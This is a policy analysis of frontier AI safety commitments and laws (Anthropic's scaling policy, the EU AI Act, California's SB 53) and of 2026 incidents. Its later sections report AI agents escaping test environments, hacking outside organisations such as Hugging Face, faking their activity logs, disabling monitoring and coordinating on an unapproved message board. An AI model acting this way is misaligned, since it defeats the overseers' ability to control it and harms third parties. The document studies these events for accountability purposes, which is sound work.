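This is a serious argument for the change. If a strict promise leads a company to test less honestly, outsiders might learn more about the danger from candid reports under a looser promise. But the pressure comes from letting the company judge its own tests, so Anthropic could also have reduced it by having someone else judge them. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient".

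Whether Anthropic broke its commitment depends on what it had committed to. The policy had always been open to revision, and the company had changed it three times before. The previous version even allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor built an equally dangerous model without them. Gallagher is highly critical but classifies the case as changing the rules rather than ignoring them. Anthropic also explained its decision at length, whereas Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification when xAI and Google DeepMind weakened parts of their frameworks in 2025. Google DeepMind had counted a model as dangerous if it could, for example, double the pace of AI research compared with 2020 to 2024. The new text refers only to "substantially accelerating" it, which is much harder to check.

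But people outside the company had good reason to think the pledge was firm. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his post defending the change, Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. One commenter replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that it had. If employees joined the company or officials held back from regulating it because of that pledge, they relied on a commitment that Anthropic could cancel whenever it became burdensome. That can damage trust as much as a broken promise, even if the company never violated the version of the policy in force at the time.

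Anthropic is also still a signatory of the Seoul commitments, which include a pledge to hold back a model with intolerable risks and make no exception for reckless competitors. The new policy doesn't breach that pledge, but Anthropic would breach it if it went ahead with such a model because its rivals had. Companies can rewrite their own frameworks alone, but they made the Seoul pledge to governments, so a company that no longer intends to keep it should at least have to tell them.

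Like Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, the Future of Life Institute reports. One member of its panel thinks Anthropic's decision undermined frameworks across the industry, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one developer lowers its standards, the market rewards others for following. That may happen, but Google DeepMind and xAI had loosened their frameworks months before Anthropic did, when competition was already putting pressure on all of these companies.

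### What would settle the question

The known cases are a biased sample. A company that withholds a model can announce it and take the credit, but one that quietly skips a promised test may never be found out. Compliance can also go unreported, since a company that delays a launch for two weeks to finish a promised test may see no reason to mention it. Outsiders need a list of every occasion when a model reached a threshold, including those that led to no public event.

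Anyone assessing whether developers keep their commitments would have to judge each decision against the earlier version of the commitment as well as the one in force. Suppose models reach a threshold twelve times in two years. In nine cases the company applies the safeguards it promised, and in three it relaxes the rule shortly beforehand and releases the model. The companies kept every promise under the rules in force at the time, but only 75 per cent under the rules of a year earlier. Some of the three changes might still be sensible corrections, and a dated log of changes, with the reasons and the relevant test results, would help assessors identify them.

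Even perfect records of this kind would not show why a company acted as it did. The best evidence would come from a decision where the written rule was the only strong reason to hold a model back, because the model was dangerous under the framework but attractive to customers, unlikely to embarrass the company soon, and of no particular interest to the government. Minutes and emails from the time could show whether managers treated the framework as a limit or looked for a way around it, and an auditor could report on this without publishing them. Researchers could also compare companies that had a threshold for a certain danger with companies that had none, when both finished similar models at about the same time. If only the companies with a threshold held their models back, the commitment was probably part of the reason.

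## Have binding rules changed what developers do?

A company can't cancel a legal duty the way it can cancel its own promise. The EU's duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the Commission gained the power to fine model providers on 2 August 2026. If these laws changed what developers do, their conduct should have shifted around those dates in ways that competition, public criticism and earlier pledges do not explain.

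### Six developers before and after

The table compares five American developers with Z.ai, a Chinese one. It covers only public documents and decisions.

| Developer | Before August 2025 | From August 2025 | Did it name a law as the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework and system cards | Signed the EU Code; added a Frontier Governance Framework | Yes for the Code |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy and system cards | Signed the Code; published a Frontier Compliance Framework; dropped its pledge to pause | Yes for the Code and the compliance framework; no for the pledge |
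| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework and model cards | Google signed the Code; the framework gained a threshold for harmful manipulation | Yes for the Code; it credited its own research for the threshold |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Refused to sign the Code | It gave the Code's legal uncertainty as a reason for refusing |
| xAI | Draft framework; no model card at the launch of Grok 4 | Final framework; signed the Code's safety chapter | Yes for the Code; the framework also answered an earlier pledge |
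| Z.ai | No framework, despite its Seoul pledge | Still no framework as of June 2026 | No change to explain |

Signing the Code is a direct response to the AI Act, since the Code exists only to help providers comply with it. But a signature is another promise, so changes in what companies test or publish are better evidence of the Act's effect on developers.

Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, about seven weeks after the EU duties began to apply. Unlike the American state laws, the Code covers this risk. The timing and the close match between the threshold and the Code make the Code a likely influence. But Google DeepMind attributed the addition to its own research into how AI systems manipulate people, and it may have planned the change before the Code was final.

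xAI changed more abruptly. After releasing Grok 4 without a model card, it published its final safety framework in August 2025 and a model card with its next release. The EU's duties began that month, but xAI also had an overdue Seoul pledge to meet and had faced public criticism over Grok 4. Since the final framework left out the draft's cyber thresholds, the law may have helped to produce a document with less in it.

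Anthropic's compliance framework is the one most explicitly tied to a law. The company published it in December 2025 to meet SB 53, and said its older Responsible Scaling Policy would continue alongside it as a voluntary policy. Two months later, it dropped the pledge to pause from the older document. A company with two documents can keep its firmer commitments in the voluntary one, where SB 53's duty to justify changes may not apply. OpenAI now also has two documents, so outsiders have to work out which one binds the company before they can say whether it has broken a rule.

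Z.ai published no framework under its Seoul pledge or in the first ten months after the EU duties took effect. It may not have broken any European rule, because the EU requires more disclosure to officials than to the public. According to the European Commission, providers send their safety frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports to the AI Office through a confidential platform. Every entry in the table is based on public documents, so the table will miss much of whatever the EU's rules have changed.

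### Summaries of training data

Public disclosure of training data is a better test, because the EU requires it and companies have strong reasons to resist. Nobody would fill in the Commission's template for summarising training content without the law. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) say in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that developers used to disclose more about their data and became secretive to gain a competitive advantage and avoid liability.

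For most of the first year, the largest developers published little. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises three companies for releasing new models without the required summary, although all three had signed the Code. The group, which had wanted precise figures for the size and composition of datasets, also objects that the template accepts broad ranges.

In March 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues assessed five summaries, mainly from open-source developers. Four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus, while Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. According to Bertuzzi (2026), an AI Office official said that month that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones were hesitant to share information. Small research teams had produced summaries, so the work involved is a poor excuse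 for the large companies.

The situation had changed by 7 August 2026, five days after the Commission gained the power to fine providers. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the Dublin accountability research lab AIAL, counts 39 public summaries and estimates that 20 models lacked one, excluding models with 2027 deadlines. On those figures, about two-thirds of the models that owed a summary had one.

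The two counts are not strictly comparable. Blankvoort and colleagues may have missed some summaries in March, developers released more models over the following months, and AIAL calls its estimate of the gaps preliminary. Still, AIAL reports that many additional providers had published summaries when enforcement began. Because the duty had already applied for a year by then, the prospect of a fine seems to have influenced these companies more than the duty itself.

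Maynard writes in a personal blog that Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had still not used the template and instead described their training data in a paragraph of a model card. He does not list OpenAI or Google, which suggests that both had published summaries since March, though a blog is weak evidence. Maynard attributes the gaps largely to the transition period for older models, but that period does not cover one of his examples, Anthropic's Fable 5, which came out in June 2026. If his account is right, Anthropic was required to publish a summary for that model and had not done so.

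A company can also publish a summary that fills in every field of the template but gives so little detail that copyright holders can't tell whether it used their work. Blankvoort and colleagues designed their assessment partly to help the Commission judge whether companies give enough detail.

### The Commission's first requests

The Commission followed up within weeks. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August 2026 that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week, asking AI developers to detail their safety practices. The lawyer Mätzler dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His firm represents providers, so he is well placed to know. Mondaq gives 29 August, which cannot be right if Euractiv described the requests on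 26 August.

The requests covered copyright, including the training summaries, and safety. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the safety questions covered how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. Because these questions are about what developers do in practice, the answers could be much more useful than another published framework.

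The widely reported figure of more than 30 companies counts those that received information requests, not violations. Euractiv gives the figure for the copyright requests alone, while *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) and *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (Boursorama, 2026) give it for both subjects together. Virkkunen said the copyright requests went to companies that had not published the template or had not answered informal questions. A company that had published a summary could therefore still have received a request, so fewer than 30 companies may have lacked one.

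Virkkunen said some developers received no safety request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Such contact is another way the law could change conduct without the public knowing. For example, an official could tell a company privately that its security plan has a gap, and the company might close the gap to avoid a formal investigation.

In October Virkkunen said the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies that she did not name, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The Commission can now demand answers from Chinese companies that sell models in the EU, a power no voluntary scheme gave anyone.

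If a company ignored a request, the Commission would send a second one and could fine the company only if it ignored that one too, according to Euractiv. Mätzler says supervision before August had been very cooperative and that the requests show officials now expect companies to have prepared. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on the models. These steps show that the Commission is willing to use its powers, but they will be evidence of changed conduct only when a company alters a safeguard or publishes something because of them.

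### Complaints and doubts in California

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. In February 2026, about five weeks after it took effect, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework seemed to require.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. Under its narrower reading, the framework requires the safeguards only for models that can also act on their own for long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability in the substitute tests the company used, and OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group agreed.

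A year earlier, only OpenAI's reputation would have been at stake. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can take OpenAI to court, where he would have to show that the framework should be read as requiring the missing safeguards. OpenAI could not rely entirely on good faith, because the law's exception for reasonable mistakes covers a company's statements, not its duty to follow its framework. But the possible fine is small for a company of its size, and OpenAI can rewrite unclear wording in the framework before its next release. No public ruling has settled the question.

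The episode is mixed evidence that SB 53 works. The law did not stop OpenAI from releasing the model despite the doubt about its own rule, though critics thought the release unlawful. But OpenAI disclosed the doubt in its safety report. SB 53 punishes false statements about compliance, which gives a company good reason to disclose such doubts, although OpenAI's staff might have done so anyway.

At a hearing on 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported the remark, which she made during a discussion of an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company. State officials had concluded that the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold. The Attorney General has announced an investigation into the attack,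 though he could rely on laws other than SB 53.

Bauer-Kahan did not accuse any company of a breach. She said that no frontier company's models had reached the thresholds for an incident report when the law passed, so an absence of reports at that stage would have been consistent with full compliance. But after seven months, she did not know whether companies were following the law, even though she headed the committee that had analysed the bill. That does more to weaken the case for disclosure than to suggest a breach, because supporters defend SB 53 mainly as a source of information that lawmakers can use.

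The lack of an audit requirement explains much of her uncertainty. Without one, the state needs a whistleblower, an incident or an admission like OpenAI's to find out whether a company's engineers follow its framework.

### Smaller developers and company staff

Only a few companies train frontier models, but the EU's basic duties apply to many more developers. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, looked for a response among people who share models, datasets and applications on Hugging Face. They collected all its public repositories created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission's power to fine began. They then searched for references to the AI Act in the descriptive pages, or cards, that accompany most repositories, in users' discussions, and in the notes developers write when they change a file. Two people independently classified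 each result.

Of about 4.2 million repository cards, 1,394 (roughly one in 3,000) mentioned the Act in a relevant way. Among these, 1,129 made a statement about compliance or responsibility, usually in a sentence or a short paragraph. Some owners said their model complied, and others said users had to ensure compliance themselves. Few explained how anyone had met a requirement. One owner claimed that the model was exempt because it fell below the Act's compute threshold of 10^23 operations, but that number appears only in the Commission's non-binding guidelines.

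These results do not show that nearly everyone on Hugging Face breaks the law, because many repositories hold datasets, small models or abandoned experiments that the general-purpose duties do not cover. A developer can also meet a requirement without naming the Act, and the study counted only records in English. The largest closed models are not on the platform. However, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues point out that statements about GDPR compliance are common, so developers do not always stay silent about European law.

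Users also provided little scrutiny. The study found 41 relevant discussions, 15 of which alleged a violation. One person started ten of those 15, and other users reported that person as a spammer in three cases.

One discussion contains a rare case of a developer naming the Act as a reason for withdrawing models. The owner of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two older image generators, said it had retired them partly to "get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" and partly to simplify its range of models. The case supports critics of regulation as much as defenders, since the visible result was that users lost two models. Nothing in the discussion suggests that either model was especially dangerous.

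Law can also affect decisions inside companies before it applies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, the synthesis that warned of symbolic compliance, reviews 161 studies of people who build or manage AI systems. It finds that companies have made responsible-AI work more professional and routine, but that practitioners often still lack training and organisational support. It recommends that policymakers use the "signaling power of anticipated regulation" to get companies to build their capacity. This is plausible, because a safety manager who asks for five more staff is more likely to get them if a regulator may demand results in a year.

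The review is better at explaining how such influence works than at measuring it. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. An interviewed employee may sincerely believe that a coming law secured the budget when a customer's demand or a scandal did more. The review covers all kinds of AI work, and its studies run only to August 2025, before SB 53 and just as the EU's duties on models began.

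The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, compiled by a Stanford-led team, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. In the 2025 edition, published four months after the EU duties began to apply, companies were especially secretive about training data, which the EU's new summaries are meant to cover.

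That fall suggests that passing a law is not enough to make companies more open, but the editions are not directly comparable. In 2025 the researchers changed the indicators to ask more about data and monitoring, and they added companies such as xAI, which scored only 14. The results are consistent with the slow start of the training summaries. However, the researchers finished before the Commission could fine anyone, so the results don't show what happened after enforcement began.

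### How much the law explains

Some developers were already doing most of what the new rules require voluntarily, as Stelling and colleagues found for the Code's third draft and the California Legislature found for safety frameworks. A company that publishes a framework in 2026 might therefore have done so even without the law.

Companies would not necessarily have done all this without the laws, either. CSIS argues that the laws and company practice evolved together. Developers wrote frameworks, legislators borrowed from them, and the developers commented on the drafts and revised their own documents while they waited. Some of the early frameworks may have been a response to expected regulation, either to prepare for it or to persuade governments that they did not need it. In that case, some of the voluntary practice that now makes the laws seem unnecessary exists because companies expected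 regulation.

This influence in both directions makes it impossible to divide the credit exactly. One advantage of a statute over a voluntary framework is that it also binds companies that do not volunteer, such as Meta under the AI Act. The training summaries are the best evidence of this effect, since many providers published one only as enforcement began.

A statute can also let someone enforce a company's promise. California's Attorney General can enforce OpenAI's framework, but there is no public case in which this power made a company delay or change a release. The effect may grow if he wins a case, because other companies would then read their own frameworks more carefully before a launch. They might test more thoroughly, or remove any sentence specific enough to be used against them.

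The evidence is weakest on whether law makes a commitment harder to withdraw. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, so the law didn't prevent companies from dropping commitments. It may have made them explain such changes, since Anthropic justified its change more fully than Google DeepMind and xAI had justified theirs before the law applied. But this is a single case, and Anthropic had good reasons to defend such a prominent change even without a legal duty.

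The EU's design could make withdrawal harder because the Commission can object to a weaker framework. Whether it has ever done so is not public.

### Evidence due in 2027

Several events in 2027 will make the law's effect easier to measure, including the first annual report on critical safety incidents from California's Office of Emergency Services. A report with no incidents would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that nothing serious happened, that companies failed to report, or that the legal definition was too narrow. The Office could make this clearer by also stating how many incident reports it received, how many it rejected, and how many came from the public.

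An upcoming EU deadline will provide a natural experiment. According to the European Commission, providers must summarise the training data of their older models by 2 August 2027. They have little commercial reason to do this for models that newer ones have replaced, so if few summaries exist that spring and most appear in July, the deadline will be the obvious cause. Some companies may instead retire their old models, as the owner of Stable Diffusion did, and researchers should count those withdrawals too.

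Future editions of the transparency index could separate the law's effect from the general trend by comparing legally required items with the rest. If the average score rose from 40 to 60 on required items but fell from 40 to 30 on the others, the 20-point rise would understate the law's effect, because the required items would probably have fallen too without a law. A better estimate would be 30 points, though even that could be too high if companies had moved staff from voluntary disclosures to compulsory ones.

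Enforcement decisions would provide the most direct evidence. A decision on a disputed release could establish what the company had promised, which tests it ran, and what its managers said about the law when they approved the launch. The Commission could provide similar evidence without naming companies by publishing how many answered its August requests, how many then changed a security measure or gave evaluators more access, and how many had already planned to.

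## How the rules performed in the agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an evaluation. OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The attack allows a more direct comparison of regulatory regimes than the slow changes in company documents do, because the facts are the same for every regime.

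| Regime | Did it cover the attack? | Was a report due? | To whom and by when | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No, according to the state | No | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days, if covered | The Attorney General sued under other laws |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Disputed | Only if the Act applies | AI Office; the Code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | OpenAI briefed officials, and the Commission later requested information |
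| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Not yet in force | No | The state, within 72 hours, from January 2027 | Nothing |
| White House (2023) and Seoul commitments | Only in general terms | No | No set recipient or deadline | No penalty available |
| US testing order of June 2026 | No, it concerns voluntary access before release | No | Not applicable | Nothing required |
| California SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Arguably | Probably | Attorney General, within 72 hours | Never became law |

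No regime then in force clearly required OpenAI to report the attack to anyone. The reasons differ between California and Europe.

### Why SB 53 did not apply

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. He gives no reason in the quoted answer, but the wording of the law, which Counsel Stack reprints, limits what it could be.

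Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, either "death or bodily injury" or a catastrophe. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but no public account of the attack describes either kind of harm.

The attack came closest to the fourth kind of incident, which requires no injury and covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". The outside investigators found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception of this kind. The law excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", but that exclusion probably doesn't apply because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, not whether they would deceive the company. The exclusion appears only in this fourth kind, although Mission Local describes the whole reporting duty as limited to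 incidents outside an evaluation.

The attack probably failed to meet the last condition, that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Under SB 53, an unsupervised cyberattack is a possible route to catastrophe, but the danger must be of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI could argue that a break-in at one company showed no such danger. An official could reply that hundreds of agents cooperating against an outside target showed how a much larger attack might happen. The law contains no test for choosing between these readings, and the developer is the first to judge when it decides whether to file.

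A spokesperson for the Office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a reasonable ground for excluding a stolen laptop or a phishing email, but a poor one for excluding an attack that the models carried out themselves, because the Legislature passed SB 53 mainly to learn about such risks.

The gap in California's rules comes from the amount of harm its definition of an incident requires, not from the stage at which the attack happened. According to Counsel Stack, the Office's reporting form must ask whether an incident involved internal use of a model, so legislators expected some incidents to happen before release. Illinois copied the definition, so its shorter deadline would not have helped.

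A later discovery may fit SB 53 better than the Hugging Face attack does. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The agents were not in a test designed to provoke deception, and the controls were OpenAI's own. The company could still dispute that this behavior increased catastrophic risk. Because SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

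### Would the vetoed bill have covered it?

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local, "I believe this incident would have been covered by SB 1047". The bill's final text supports his claim more strongly on reporting than on prevention.

SB 1047 defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm in any of four ways. Two of them fit the attack well: a model acting on its own in ways no user requested, and a critical failure of technical controls. The definition did not require an injury or exclude evaluations. A developer would have had to tell the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. OpenAI might have argued that the attack did not demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, but its case would have been weaker than under SB 53, which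 requires deception as well as a material increase in risk.

The bill's ban on unreasonable risk gives Wiener less support, because neither the ban nor the required safety tests applied to a model that a developer used only for training or "reasonable evaluation". The state could have argued that an evaluation was not reasonable if agents could reach the internet from it, but a court would have had to decide.

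Other duties would have applied during testing, including the written safety protocol, the shutdown capability and, from 2026, the annual audit. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local that mandatory audits and the duty to take further measures could have helped prevent such incidents. An auditor might have found the weakness in OpenAI's test environment, though an annual visit could easily have missed it. A shutdown capability helps only if someone knows it is needed. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* notes OpenAI's claim that it learned of its loss of control only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

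Wiener is therefore probably right that the bill would have required a report to the state. It is much less clear whether it would have stopped the attack. Governor Newsom, who vetoed the bill, has since signed an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

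### The European dispute over models in testing

The EU's definition of a serious incident can include a cyberattack that injures nobody. The dispute is whether the AI Act applies to an unreleased model.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the interview, also quotes him as saying it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes a test as one that someone has put into service. The Act's text supports him well, because it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

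An anonymous Commission official said, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison explains why the Commission wants this power, but it is a weaker argument that the Act grants it, because an experimental model does not obviously become a product by breaking out of a test. The Commission has a better textual argument in Article 55, which requires providers to assess and mitigate risks that stem from development. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But Article 55 applies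 only to models that meet the Act's definition, so the Commission would have to connect the experimental version to a model on the market. It may also have to explain how powers that began on 2 August cover an attack in July, although the underlying duties had applied for almost a year.

The Commission's position would also make enforcement depend partly on luck. If two developers ran the same dangerous test in equally weak isolation, and only one developer's agents got out and broke into a company with European customers, only that developer would face enforcement. The threat of a fine might still encourage both to improve their isolation, but officials could not intervene just because they found a weak test environment.

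OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code of Practice, which also covers development and internal use. This doesn't resolve the dispute, because a company can be fined only for breaching the Act, not for breaching the Code alone.

European regulators tend to associate danger with the release of a system. According to AWP, Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Following that advice would not have prevented these incidents, because the agents did their damage before they were released.

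The EU did better at getting information early. On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of their incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. If OpenAI learned of its role only from Hugging Face, its briefing may well have met the Code's five-day deadline, though officials did not say whether it contained what a formal report requires. The companies may have briefed the Commission because of the Act, or because they wanted good relations with it before it gained the power to fine them.

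### The requests for information and their current state

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies over the hacks. The AI Office had found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them formal requests. Virkkunen confirmed in a speech in Dublin the same day that the Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring.

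These may all be requests that the Office sent in August, not new ones. The topics match those of the August safety requests, as Mondaq describes them. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, points out that Virkkunen did not name the companies in Dublin, and that she had told a panel of scientific advisers on 9 October that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models worldwide.

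Bloomberg gives better evidence of a second round of questions. Its sources say that the Commission contacted OpenAI and Anthropic in October, asking for details of the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. The August questions concerned general practices, so the October contact was most likely a separate, more specific request, but the Commission has not publicly distinguished the two.

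Bloomberg's sources also say that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as December, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of early December, the EU had not publicly found that either company broke the Act. Formal proceedings could lead to the first court ruling on whether the Act covers escaped test models.

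### Australia's Medicare and Anthropic's three breaches

Two other cases show how much depends on when a company discovers an incident and which deadline then applies.

OpenAI learned in August that its agents had gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reported this on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. Even a 10-day delay would have missed both a 72-hour deadline and the Code's five-day one. The report would have met California's 15-day deadline only if OpenAI learned of the access on or after 26 August.

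None of these deadlines clearly applied. SB 53 would probably not have required a report, because access to health data isn't a bodily injury. The Commission's argument about escaped models depends on an effect on the EU market, and access to an Australian government system has no obvious effect there. A severe privacy incident could thus fall outside both main regimes for frontier AI, leaving Australia to rely on its own laws and OpenAI's willingness to tell the government.

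Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), so the public may have learned of the earliest breach more than three months after it happened. Anthropic may not have noticed the breaches at the time, so the delay does not show that it hid them. OpenAI's disclosure nine days earlier may have prompted Anthropic to look for the breaches or to announce them.

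All these reporting deadlines start when the company discovers the incident or has reason to believe it happened, so a company that monitors its tests badly gets more time than one that monitors them well. According to the California Attorney General, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. Cutting every deadline to an hour would not fix this problem unless legislators also required monitoring that can detect an escape and someone checked that it works.

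According to Bot Mutiny, Virkkunen's scientific advisers warned her that many incidents may go unreported. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that she has also mentioned incidents involving Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators.

### What the outside investigators could examine

Much of the public evidence about the Hugging Face attack comes from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI let them use its records to study what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered an unapproved message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

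OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, though it acknowledged having detected irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. At the company's request, they also agreed not to investigate:

- how effective the relevant safeguards were
- how extensive the security failures were
- how well OpenAI investigated and fixed the problem

The investigators could therefore establish how the agents behaved, but not whether the people responsible for them had acted reasonably. The attack would be much harder to excuse if managers had dismissed a warning in May than if nobody could have recognised the warning, but most of that period lay outside the investigation. Calvin praised the report but told Mission Local that it contained almost nothing about OpenAI's organisational failures.

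There may have been good reasons for some of the limits. The two groups published in late August, about five weeks after OpenAI announced the attack, and a full review of the company's decisions would have taken longer. The risk of lawsuits may have been another reason, but it also gave OpenAI a motive to keep investigators away from the questions that mattered most for its liability. From 2028, the annual audits in Illinois could cover part of what OpenAI excluded.

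### Why the companies paused

After the attack, both companies stopped some of their work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) for two weeks. It says in *Path to Astra* that it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

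OpenAI paused work again in September, saying it would stop all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the decision to an agent that got around internet restrictions during training on 20 September. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI was responding quickly to a new failure if the first account is right, or to problems that had just become public if the second is.

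No AI law in force explicitly required these pauses, and no government is known to have ordered them. The law may still have influenced the decisions to pause. The Commission had gained its power to fine on 2 August, and California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had announced his investigation by early September. A company that let its agents attack someone else while officials were asking about the first attack would have found it very hard to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

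OpenAI's framework probably explains part of what happened in August. It requires safeguards during development for models at the Critical level, and on 7 August the company said it could not rule out its Astra model reaching that level in cybersecurity. The September pause is harder to attribute to the framework, because an agent can escape without its model reaching a new capability threshold. Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause, so the pledge cannot explain its decision.

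Publicity is a plausible cause, since OpenAI announced its first pause four weeks after disclosing the attack, when it was under heavy criticism. But its influence is easy to exaggerate, because even a company under no scrutiny would have had reason to stop running agents that it could not contain and that could damage its own systems. The complaint against OpenAI alleges that its agents once gained administrator-level access to critical internal systems.

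The incidents are therefore the best explanation for the pauses, with publicity and legal exposure giving the companies more reason to stop. The pauses are modest support for self-governance, because the companies accepted delays that no regulator had ordered. But they acted only after their agents had broken into other organisations, and OpenAI decides for itself when its new safeguards are good enough to resume.

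### Investigations under older laws

California's strongest response has come through laws that don't mention AI. Attorney General Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. In *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), he says developers must make sure their models don't carry out cyberattacks, "either during model testing and development or once models are placed into service". On that view, it doesn't matter whether a model was still being tested or already in service, a distinction that complicates the European case.

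Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and endangered others by testing models it knew to be dangerous. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he considers unlawful.

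OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published, including the independent ones, and to its stronger safeguards. His first point is partly fair, since Anthropic's models also broke into outside organisations, but each company can still be negligent when a problem is widespread. The independent reports only partly support OpenAI's defence, because the people who wrote them had agreed not to examine how effective the safeguards were.

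According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Some of these cases may have been minor, and the state says OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all of them. Officials obtained the figure through a general investigative power, after the incident law designed for frontier AI had failed to require a report on the best-known case.

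If Bonta wins, companies will have more reason to keep their public promises about safety, but also more reason to make fewer of them. The nuisance claim doesn't discourage promises, because it concerns the danger OpenAI allegedly created, regardless of what the company promised. The claims remain unproven, and courts will have to decide whether nuisance law applies to the risk of future cyberattacks.

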